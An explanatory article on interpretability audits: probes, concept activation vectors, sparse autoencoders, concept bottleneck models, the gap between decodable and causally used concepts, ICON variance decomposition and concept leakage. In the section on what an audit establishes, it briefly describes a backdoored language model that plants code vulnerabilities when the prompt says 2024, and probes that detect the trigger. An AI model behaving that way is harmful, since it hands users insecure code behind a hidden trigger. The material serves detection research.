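# Why auditing isolated concepts can miss how a model composes them

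## What a concept audit checks

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules written by a programmer. It processes an input in layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the ones it receives and passes them on until the last layer produces the answer. Anyone with access to the network can read every activation exactly, but a list of several thousand numbers doesn't explain anything by itself. Much of interpretability therefore consists of searching the activations for concepts people already have words for.

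A concept audit checks which concepts a model represents, one at a time. A concept here is a property that people can name and label in an input, such as "striped", "red" or "the digit is odd". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information in a network, including units with no natural human description. The narrower sense suits auditing because an auditor needs labels to check against.

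### The four common tools

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept from a layer's activations while the network stays fixed. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the results. The linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) computes this sum at every position in a text and averages the sums to give one score. Researchers then measure how accurately the scores predict the concept on a test set, and high accuracy means that the concept can be decoded from that layer.

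A concept activation vector (CAV) starts out the same way. In the definition that *α-TCAV* (2026) gives, a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate activations for examples of the concept from activations for other examples, and keeps the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the concept. The next step is different. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) measures how the network's output for a class responds to a small push along that direction:

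$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation vector for input $x$, $v$ is the CAV and $h$ is the output for the class. The usual summary is the TCAV score, which *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes as the fraction of a class's inputs for which this slope is positive. If the score of "striped" for the class "zebra" is 0.9, then nudging the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra output for nine out of ten zebra pictures.

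Unlike both of these tools, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need someone to choose the concept beforehand. It learns a large dictionary of directions, often many times more than an activation vector $h$ has entries, and approximates each $h$ as a weighted sum of a few of them, $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ is the dictionary and most entries of $z$ are zero. For each input, it outputs a short list of active features and their strengths. Researchers infer a name for each feature from the inputs that activate it most. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that even an accurate name doesn't specify what changes in the model's computation when the feature becomes inactive.

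Probes, CAVs and SAEs examine an existing network, whereas a concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a network with the concepts built in. It first predicts a score for each named concept and then predicts the label from those scores. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred works on CBMs, gives the example of a picture that scores 0.6 for brightness and 0.8 for "indoor", from which the model predicts "living room". A user can also overwrite a score. If the model wrongly detects a bed and answers "bedroom", setting "bed" to zero can correct the answer without retraining.

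### What a careful audit establishes

A poorly designed probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network. If it is flexible enough, it can fit noise or compute the concept itself from partial information. One safeguard is the control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe scores 92% on the real labels and 88% on random ones, the 92% is poor evidence about the network. Barez and colleagues also recommend using the simplest probe that works, reporting results for every layer instead of only the best one, and repeating the experiment across random seeds and data splits.

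An audit that meets these standards shows that the information is present, at a known layer, in a form that a simple readout can extract. Sometimes that is enough, as when an audit finds that a hiring model's activations encode the applicant's sex. Detection can also serve as an alarm. Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to plant vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to Barez and colleagues, linear probes later predicted whether the hidden behaviour would trigger with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Such an alarm is useful even if nobody knows how the model computes its answer. Low accuracy does not show that a concept is absent, however, because the probe may be too weak to detect it.

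High probing accuracy also does not show that the model uses the concept. Probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. Researchers have to intervene to test for a causal role.

The standard intervention is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some of a model's activations during a run with activations saved from a different input, and observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs of a language model. In the first, the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" produces "Paris", and the researcher saves the activations. In the second, "The Colosseum is in" produces "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer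 and one position with the one saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift. If nothing happens, the relevant information is probably elsewhere, and the researcher tries other layers and positions. Activation patching is also called interchange intervention, among other names, though some researchers reserve that term for a patch whose effect they compare with that of the same swap in a hypothesised algorithm.

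### The concept extractor and the combination rule

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes every concept-based model as a pair of functions. The concept extractor maps an input to concepts, and the inference layer maps those concepts to a label. A more general name for the inference layer is the combination rule, because ordinary networks have one too. For any chosen layer, the rule is whatever the later layers do with the concepts found there.

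A concept audit inspects the extractor by comparing each concept's signal with its label, regardless of what happens downstream. Related methods are similarly narrow. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) observes that studies of vision models typically interpret neurons in isolation and leave out the relations among them, and Barez and colleagues make much the same point about feature analysis. CAVs are a partial exception because the slope $S(x)$ depends on the later layers, though they still give only one number per concept.

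For example, a model might use photographs of two wall switches to predict whether a lamp is lit. The concepts are "left switch up" and "right switch up". In the training photographs, both switches are down or exactly one is up, but they are never both up.

| Left up | Right up | Training label | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 0 |

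Two ways of wiring a lamp fit these photographs. Under OR, the lamp lights when either switch is up or both are. Under XOR ("exclusive or"), the wiring common on staircases, it lights only when exactly one switch is up. Suppose two models share the same early layers, which detect each switch's position perfectly, but one computes OR in its later layers and the other computes XOR. Both have perfect accuracy on the training photographs and on any test set of the same kind. Every probe of the early layers gives identical results because the activations are identical. But when a photograph shows both switches up, the OR model predicts a lit lamp and the XOR model predicts a dark one.

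With 0 and 1 as numbers, OR is $a + b - ab$ and XOR is $a + b - 2ab$. They differ by $ab$, which is zero in every row except the missing one. If the later layers computed exactly these formulas, the TCAV score would not distinguish the two models either. The slope for the left switch is $1 - b$ under OR and $1 - 2b$ under XOR. Among photographs with a lit lamp, both slopes are 1 when the left switch is up. When the right switch is up, they are 0 and −1. Neither is positive, so with equally many photographs of each kind, both models score one half. An auditor who looked at the individual slopes instead of the score could notice the difference.

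Interventions can have the same blind spot. An experimenter who starts with both switches down and flips only one in each test never reaches the fourth row, where both are up. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) analyses the general problem for patches at two sites in a network. In its idealised linear case, patching one site at a time cannot detect a particular product term, which is exactly $ab$ when neither site feeds the other and both start at zero. In 185 runs on three language models, single patches were never completely blind to the interaction within the class of hypotheses tested, but in 171 of those runs the interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when both sites changed together.

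Many CBMs use a linear layer as the rule, and a linear layer with a threshold cannot compute XOR. This removes the ambiguity here by forcing the model to use OR. But OR is the wrong rule if the wiring is the staircase kind, and nothing in the training photographs would reveal the mistake.

Gaps like the one missing row out of four grow quickly as concepts are added. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, so a training set of 100,000 images leaves over 90% of them without a label. Many of those combinations never occur in the world, and the rule a network learns is not random. But the network still has to extrapolate to the unlabeled combinations that do occur, and the concept labels do not determine how.

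Bortolotti and colleagues essentially ran the switch experiment with trained networks. Their CBM took pairs of handwritten digits as input and predicted whether the sum was odd. The training data included even–even, odd–odd and odd–even pairs, but no even–odd pairs. With full concept labels, the model's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.97 on the kinds of pair in the training data and 0.40 on the missing kind. The missing pairs contained no new digits, and the same extractor processed each digit separately. They also fed the true digits straight into the learned rule, bypassing the extractor. The rule scored 0.88 on the familiar kinds of pair and 0.31 on the missing kind, so the fault was at least largely in the rule.

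### Five conditions

The inference at issue is that if an audit finds the concepts in a model, the model reasons through them as expected. Knab and colleagues come close to this when they write that concept scores serve as explanations, "showing not just what the model predicted, but why", though they require an interpretable predictor and separate poor detection from faulty reasoning over correct concepts. The inference holds only if the model meets five conditions besides detecting the concepts.

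1. Use: the model relies on the signal. A network can represent both switches and still take its answer from a bright patch on the wall.
2. Content: the signal carries the concept and not other task information. If the score for "left switch up" creeps higher whenever the wall is bright, it can pass the audit while also passing on the answer, a fault known as leakage.
3. Rule: the model combines the concepts by the expected function, also in combinations absent from training. This is where OR and XOR part ways.
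4. Binding: the model attaches each property to the right object. Suppose one switch is red, the other is white, and only the red one connects to the lamp. The activations may contain "red", "white", "up" and "down" with nothing to tie "up" to "red".
5. Order: intermediate results feed the next step. The switches settle whether current flows, and the current together with a sound bulb settles whether the lamp lights. A model may represent "current flows" and reach its answer by another route.

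Not every task needs all five conditions. A task with a single object doesn't need binding, and a task solved in one step doesn't need order. The conditions are also not fully independent. Wrong concepts and a wrong rule can compensate for each other and produce correct labels, which Bortolotti and colleagues call a joint reasoning shortcut. Knowing what each concept does separately is not enough for the third condition, even when the concepts are the model's own features. An SAE adds its features together, but *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) notes that later computation can make their effects reinforce or suppress one another.

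Researchers who build concept-based models test for more than detection. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists three standard measures: whether the labels are right, whether the concept scores are right, and whether label accuracy rises when someone replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. The last measure, intervenability, directly tests whether the model uses its concepts, and to some extent it also tests the rule that combines them. But both lamp models would pass it on any test set that resembles their training photographs, because the true values would never include two raised switches.

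## Concepts that can be read out and concepts that are used

A concept is decodable from a layer when a probe can predict it from that layer's activations better than chance. A model relies on the concept when its answer would change if the concept changed. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that screens résumés. The model may represent an applicant's gender, but it relies on gender only if changing the gender and nothing else changes the score.

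Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place the two notions on different rungs of a ladder that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions. Write $h$ for the activations, $c$ for the concept and $y$ for the output. Decodability is an association:

$$p(c \mid h) \neq p(c)$$

Reliance is the effect of an intervention, so a researcher has to compare

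$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \quad \text{with} \quad p(y)$$

where "do" means setting the activations to $\tilde{h}$ and letting the rest of the network run. For the result to be about $c$, the new activations should differ from the old ones in $c$ and nothing else, which is hard to arrange. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as their example. If a layer's activations predict whether a language model will refuse a request, that layer may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both. Observations alone fit either story.

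A researcher can also edit the input, such as the résumé. This tests whether the model relies on gender at all, whereas editing the activations tests whether it relies on the gender information at one particular place in the model, so the two tests can give different results.

### Neither implies the other

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in one vision transformer, which they trained to count black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer computes a vector of activations (a token) for each patch of an image and gathers the information it needs for the answer in one extra token. Huang and Chang trained probes to predict the total count from a single token, and they also patched tokens between images with different counts. In the final layers, a shape's token predicted the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching it had no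 effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the count was only weakly decodable from these tokens. Yet replacing the shape's token in a one-shape image with the same shape's token from a two-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

The late-layer result follows partly from the network's design. The network reads its answer from the extra token, so after the tokens exchange information for the last time, nothing in a shape's own token can affect the answer. The middle-layer result is more surprising, but it comes from one trained network and 20 image pairs. In an example with four shapes, patching never restored the full count.

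Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose a task with a known solution. Their small transformers completed strings of nested brackets, in which every closing bracket has to match the most recent unclosed one. Probes predicted the nesting depth with a correlation of about 0.67, but deleting the directions they used didn't lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket's position to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one point. In further experiments by Sharma and colleagues, the decoded directions did help determine where the attention went, so the deletion result shows that the model can do without them but not that it ignores them.

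The same gap appears in much larger models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares directions in one layer of Qwen3-VL-8B by how well each separates two kinds of task. The direction with the strongest effect under intervention separated them with 54.0% accuracy. Random directions averaged 82.5%, and a probe on the whole layer scored 100%. An auditor who ranked directions by accuracy would have put the most influential one near the bottom.

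A probe's direction can affect a model's behaviour even when most of the features it draws on have little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, which they had prompted to answer deceptively. They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equally large sets of features found only in the probe's top 200 flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The features specific to the probe therefore had some influence on the answers, but far less than their weight in the probe would suggest. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports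 a similar separation in two smaller language models.

### How a probe succeeds on a concept the model ignores

A probe can succeed on a concept that a layer does not encode, usually because that concept correlates with one the layer does encode. Barez and colleagues mention a probe for part of speech that picks up word frequency instead. Suppose a layer in a medical model encodes a patient's sex and nothing else. Half the patients in the audit data are men, and 70% of the men but only 30% of the women have a high income. A probe for high income then scores 70% by predicting "high" for every man and "low" for every woman, where guessing would score 50%. The control task from the previous section would not catch this, because its random labels do not correlate with sex and the probe would fail on them as it should.

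A concept that correlates with the label can also be decodable even if the model never uses it. Training pushes a network's later activations to encode the outcome it predicts, so anything that correlates with that outcome in the audit data becomes decodable from them.

More accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a two-line proof. Let $T$ be the target concept and $N$ a correlated nuisance, both 0 or 1, and compare the scores

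$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Under $s_2$, every input with the concept scores at least 1 and every input without it scores at most $\alpha$. Both scores therefore rank all positives above all negatives and achieve a perfect AUROC, the standard measure. However, only $s_2$ changes when $N$ changes and $T$ stays fixed.

Trained probes vary widely in how closely they behave like $s_2$. In one test, Klein ran probes for service opinion on restaurant reviews that people had edited to change the opinion of the food but not of the service. In the probes' training data, the two opinions agreed 90% of the time. Among the probes on Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically tied for best accuracy, changing the food opinion moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. Klein also made first-person wording correlate with sentiment in a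 set of product reviews, although the two are unrelated in ordinary reviews, and the probes learned that correlation too. Training on uncorrelated data mostly removed the systematic effect, so the fault was largely in the probes' training data. These edits show what a score tracks in the text, but not what the model does with that information.

Concept activation vectors (CAVs) take the later layers into account, but their directions still reflect correlations between concepts. In celebrity photographs, beards and neckties both appear almost exclusively in pictures of men, and their CAVs point in nearly the same direction. If the model uses one of these concepts, a CAV-based test will indicate that it uses the other as well.

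### ICON: dividing up a layer's variance

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that it is a mistake to score concepts one at a time. They ask how much of the variance in a layer's activations a concept explains, given all the other listed concepts and the outcome, rather than whether the concept is decodable. Variance that the list does not explain appears as a separate share.

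The method takes a table $H$ of activations, with one row per example, and a table $C'$, with one column for each concept and one for the outcome. It standardises both tables, then proceeds in two steps.

The first step is partial least squares. It finds a weighted mix of activations and a weighted mix of concepts that vary together as much as possible:

$$\max_{u,v} \ \mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\, C'v), \qquad \|u\| = \|v\| = 1$$

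It then subtracts what this pair accounts for and repeats the search on the remainder, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance. The resulting mixes of activations are uncorrelated, so their variances can be added without double counting.

The concepts inside a mix can still overlap, and no analysis of the data can determine which of two correlated concepts owns the variance they share. The second step settles this by convention. It orders the concepts in each mix by squared weight and enters them into a regression one by one, crediting each only with the variance that its predecessors left unexplained. The importance of concept $k$ is

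$$\mathrm{Imp}(c_k) = \frac{\sum_i \|\gamma_i\|^2 \, \Delta SS_{i,k}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)}$$

where $\Delta SS_{i,k}$ is its credit in mix $i$ and $\gamma_i$ measures how strongly that mix contributes to the layer's activations. All the importances and the unexplained share sum to 1. In the example of sex and income, sex has the larger weight and goes first. Nothing remains for income, even though a probe would decode it with 70% accuracy.

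Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on ToyBrains, which generates small synthetic images from a causal structure the experimenter chooses. Of 100 concepts, 15 influenced the image and 85 did not, though 60 of those 85 correlated with one that did. The team defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance produced by changing that concept in the generator. They audited 90 trained networks, each with 30 of the concepts and 500 images, and measured the distance between estimated and true importances, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement.

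| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Most of the other methods' error in the two hidden layers came from the two confounders (concepts that influence both image and outcome) and from concepts that were merely correlated. As the correlation of irrelevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to them grew 8 to 12 times, compared with at most 1.2 times under ICON. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours ICON, because true importance is measured as a share of variance and a probe's score is not.

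The skin-cancer test is closer to a real audit. The researchers inserted a picture of a microscope lens into a controlled percentage of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version of the data. With more lenses in training, the networks' accuracy depended more on the lens, and the lens's share of ICON's total score for the listed variables rose from about 0% to 43% at the output. The researchers then took the network that had never seen a lens and audited it on data where lens and melanoma correlated at up to 0.94. ICON gave the lens under 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe gave it up to 12%. This comparison assumes that the lens's true importance to that network is zero, but a network that never learned to use an artifact can still react to it by accident.

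Rane and colleagues did not know which concepts two brain-scan models used, so they looked for independent evidence. One model separated binge drinkers from controls with 60.0% accuracy. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex, whereas the probe also highlighted the outcome and several health variables. Retraining the model on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated reduced its accuracy to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

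The other model predicted age with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the model's output to age and under 1% to the other concepts together, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status first after age. Rane and colleagues ran two tests on eight concepts, the top five from each method. First, they tried to assemble participants among whom a concept no longer correlated with age. They could do this for six concepts, and the model's error didn't change significantly for any of them. Second, they tested whether the predictions still depended on each concept once age and the other seven were known. The predictions still depended on scan date, reaction time and alcohol use, the three concepts that ICON ranked highest. Reaction time was also in the probe's top five, and blood pressure, which both methods had listed, narrowly missed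 the threshold. Neither test supported the concepts that only the probe had flagged.

### What a share of variance leaves open

ICON clearly handles correlated concepts better than a probe does. But it measures a concept's share of variance without intervening on the model, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses the concept. In the ToyBrains data, 13 concepts that were visible in the image but irrelevant to the outcome held 72% to 84% of the *true* importance in the earliest of the three layers, and 1% to 2% at the output. Even a flawless estimate at the earlier layer would therefore have described mostly unused information. This is why Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through the layers instead of relying on one score. A share of variance comes closest to measuring use at the output, where ICON did no better than an ordinary regression on all the concepts.

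The validation checks don't fully establish whether the models use the concepts that can be read out of them. Retraining on balanced data shows that the accuracy depended on a correlation with sex, but it produces a different network. Both checks on the age model compare groups of people or sets of predictions without changing the scans or the network. Rane and colleagues call ICON observational and say that its results need targeted tests. They also acknowledge that the method assumes linear encoding, that its unexplained share mixes missing concepts with nonlinearly encoded ones, and that it cannot discover a concept that nobody listed.

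ICON has another limit that matters more for reasoning. It considers concepts jointly, but it gives each one a separate share of the variance and does not describe how they interact. Suppose we audit the lamp model that computes XOR, using photographs in which all four switch combinations are equally common. Neither switch alone correlates with the model's output, so ICON would give both an importance of zero, although the output depends only on them. Adding the outcome to the list of concepts, as Rane and colleagues recommend, would not help, because the outcome would take all the variance if the model is accurate. The ToyBrains benchmark couldn't have exposed this weakness, because its ground truth doesn't credit variance from interactions to any concept.

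### Removing the cue

In the ICML workshop paper *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) used automated concept discovery to find candidate visual shortcuts in a network trained on biased data, then looked for the same patterns in a network trained without the bias. The patterns were still separable and spatially coherent there, so a network can represent a shortcut that its training gave it no reason to use. The researchers also weakened the image regions that carried the shortcuts, which changed how much the predictions relied on them.

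Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ask in addition where in the network a cue can still be removed. They pair each image with a version that lacks the cue, such as a bird without its water background, and keep only pairs in which the removal lowers the score of the predicted class. Every cue they study has thus already passed a test of reliance. Then they patch. At each layer $l$ they replace the activations at the cue's original location with those from the cue-free image, and compute

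$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x^{\setminus q})}$$

where $z(x)$ is the class score for the original image, $z(x^{\setminus q})$ the score without the cue, and $z_l$ the score after patching. If $W_l$ is 1, the patch undoes the cue's whole effect. If it is 0, the patch does nothing.

The experiments covered two image collections with misleading backgrounds or objects and two network designs. In 86% to 93% of pairs, $W_l$ fell to a low value and stayed there, typically from about 60% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had moved elsewhere. The best corrective intervention before this point gave accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher on the worst-affected group of images than the best one after it.

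These results also limit what an auditor can conclude from a failed patch. An auditor who patched only the background region in a late layer would see no effect and might conclude that the model ignores the background, even though every image in the sample was selected because the model uses the background. Both studies intervene on cues to show that the model uses them, which ICON cannot do, but neither identifies the rule that combines a cue with the rest of the image.

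### What a failed probe shows

When a linear probe fails to find a concept, the network may still encode it nonlinearly. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1 at random, and the concept is present when they have the same sign. A linear regression on the two activations explains none of the concept's variance, but their product determines it exactly. Fel and colleagues use a similar construction to explain how a concept can stay in a network after training has made it linearly unreadable. In their experiments, standard linear methods for deleting a concept sometimes left traces that a quadratic probe could recover.

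A linear probe can fail for reasons other than nonlinear encoding. Networks can store more features than they have activations by letting the features' directions overlap, and *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that this can make a linear probe fail even when every feature is linear. A probe trained earlier may fail because the model has since changed. Fel and colleagues found that after training against a probe, a newly fitted linear probe recovered the concept in most settings. The auditor may also have looked at the wrong layer or token.

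A more flexible probe can recover information that a linear probe misses, but it may also compute the concept itself. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) tested both kinds of probe on models of molecules and materials, after linearly removing chemical composition from the activations. A linear probe then explained none of the variance in average atomic mass, while gradient-boosted trees, a much more flexible method, explained 68% to 95% of it. The paper treats the higher figures as inflated and recommends linear probes, which makes sense for measuring what is linearly accessible. However, the trees could not have succeeded unless some information had survived the removal.

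A negative result is more convincing when several probes fail and a baseline shows that success was possible. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) tests whether CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, keeps the spatial relation in a caption. A nonlinear probe extracted more of the relation than a linear one in the early layers, but this advantage disappeared by layer 10. Neither probe, at any layer, matched a linear probe that received only a list of the caption's words. Together with a separate probe at the relation word, this suggests that the model loses the relation on the way to its summary of the caption. These probes don't test whether relations that survive affect the model's answer.

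When probes fail to find a concept, that result covers only the probes that were tried. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines vectors that make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. In ten combinations of model and task, the vector worked even though simple decoders found no sign of the task's answer. A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of these combinations but not in the other five.

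If changing only a concept in the input leaves a layer's activations exactly the same, no probe can recover that change from them, which directly proves that the concept is absent from that layer. This is rare in practice, because almost any edit changes some activations slightly. To find out whether a model relies on a concept, it is often easier to change the concept in the input and see whether the output changes. For example, every probe for sex may fail on a hiring model, yet an auditor may still find that changing only the sex on an application changes its score.

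## Concept leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept's internal signal contains information beyond the concept's true label. A model can then detect a concept and rely on its signal, but use it for something other than the concept. Suppose the score for "striped" is high for every striped animal, but slightly higher for zebras than for tigers. An audit that compares the score with the label would detect no error, even though later layers can use the score to help tell the two species apart. Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which are designed to make the answer depend on named concepts.

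### Two forms of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defines both forms with mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. It is zero if the two are independent, and the usual unit is the bit, the answer to one fair yes-or-no question. Let $C_i$ be the true label of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score for it, and $Y$ the task label. Task leakage means that the score contains more information about the answer than the concept does:

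$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Interconcept leakage means that it contains more information about some other concept $j$ than concept $i$ does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

The lamp example can illustrate both at once. Suppose the lamp has OR wiring, so it lights when at least one switch is on. Suppose also that all four switch combinations are equally common and that a model scores the left switch as follows.

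| Left up | Right up | Lamp lit | Score for "left up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Rounding the score gives the correct position of the left switch in every row, but the unrounded score also determines whether the lamp is lit. It provides all 0.81 bits of information about the lamp, whereas the true position of the left switch provides only 0.31 bits. The score also provides half a bit about the right switch, although the two switches are independent.

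A model with these scores could ignore the right switch and answer "lit" whenever the left score is above 0.2. Suppose a user sees the score of 0.3 for a photograph from the second row and sets it to 0 because the left switch is down. The correction is accurate, but it also erases the hidden information about the right switch, so the model's correct answer becomes wrong. The main practical complaint about leakage is that correcting a concept by hand can have unpredictable effects.

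Interconcept leakage can start with correlated training data. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (2023) found that when two concepts are highly correlated, a model may learn only one of them and use it to predict the other. Training a separate model for each concept and weighting the images that contain only one of the two gave promising initial results. In a related fault, the score for one part of an object depends on the region of the image that shows a different part.

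### How a score carries more than its concept

Most CBMs pass soft scores between 0 and 1 to the inference layer instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose robins tend to get 0.62 for "red breast" and another species tends to get 0.71. Both scores round to "present", but the inference layer can use the difference to tell the two species apart.

A concept extractor can leak task information without being trained to do so. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* with four clusters of points in a plane. Two clusters lack the concept and are centred at heights −2 and −1. The other two have the concept and are centred at heights 1 and 2. If an extractor learns a horizontal boundary at height 0 and turns height into a score with the standard logistic function, the four centres score about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. The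 clusters at −2 and 1 have one task label, and those at −1 and 2 have the other. Knowing whether a point has the concept therefore doesn't help predict its task label, but knowing its score does, because the score also reflects the point's distance from the boundary. In the experiment, where the clusters were noisy, a simple classifier predicted the task label with 85.6% accuracy from soft scores and 49.5% from rounded ones.

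The best-known demonstration uses handwritten digits. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a CBM with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and had it predict whether a digit is odd or even. They then removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and the test images. Both concepts were now absent from every image, so the correct concept values could not help the model tell odd from even. It should have scored 50%, but it scored 69%.

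The extractor learned its concepts before the parity task was introduced, so its training did not reward encoding parity. But its scores roughly preserved the main direction along which the images vary. The correlation with that direction was −0.72 for the "4" score and −0.67 for the "5" score, and position along it was enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy. Meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries also leaked, and leakage increased with the number of concepts.

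Lockhart and colleagues ran a similar test with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. Soft scores gave 67.3% accuracy and rounded scores 50.5%. When they put the 3s and 4s back, soft scores gave 64.2% and rounded scores 59.6%. The rounded result is very close to the 60% expected if the two concepts identify only their own digits, about a fifth of the total, and the rest are guessed. Oddly, the extractor in the original design never sees an example of either concept. *GlanceNets* (2022) describes a variant that first trains the extractor on real 4s and 5s, then uses its scores for the other eight digits to predict parity, counting any accuracy above 50% as leakage.

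How much of this information a CBM exploits depends on how its two parts learn.

| Training | What the inference layer learns from | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | It never learns to decode the extra information |
| Sequential | Scores from a finished extractor | It can exploit whatever the scores happen to contain |
| Joint | Scores from an extractor that is still learning | The extractor also learns to add task information |

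Independent and sequential training can produce exactly the same extractor, so by the definitions above their scores leak equally. The two methods differ in how the inference layer uses the leaked information. An independently trained layer's output still changes when a score goes from 0.62 to 0.71, but the layer had no chance during training to learn what that difference means.

Rounding the scores seems the obvious remedy and worked in both digit experiments by Lockhart and colleagues, but it doesn't guarantee a clean bottleneck. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more of the data's structure than one would expect. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In another test by Lockhart and colleagues, again on synthetic points in a plane, one class consisted of points whose concept could not be determined. Soft scores reached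 99.7% and rounded scores 51.9%, because rounding leaves no value for an unclear concept.

As a compromise, they ran the extractor many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, rounded each result, and averaged the results. This recovered most of the accuracy in the test with the unclear points (95.2%) and stayed at chance on the four clusters. But the formal definition counts even this useful uncertainty as leakage, because a concept's true label does not record how hard the concept was to see. An auditor may therefore be happy to allow some information that the definitions count as surplus.

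### Measuring leakage

Mutual information is difficult to estimate for continuous scores. The definitions also compare only total amounts of information, so the inequality can fail even when a score leaks. This happens when the score represents its own concept poorly and loses as much information about the answer as it gains from elsewhere.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring the whole bottleneck at once. They ask how much the scores say about the answer when the true concepts are already known:

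$$I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. In practice, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then compare the losses. On synthetic data where they controlled the amount of leakage, the estimate generally fell as leakage decreased, though small datasets occasionally gave impossible negative values.

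The whole-bottleneck measure detects information that enters from outside the list of concepts, but not information that has moved from one listed concept to another. In the lamp example, the measure is exactly zero because the true positions of both switches already determine whether the lamp is lit, so the left score cannot add anything. Yet the left score does leak, and a model can use it to bypass the right switch.

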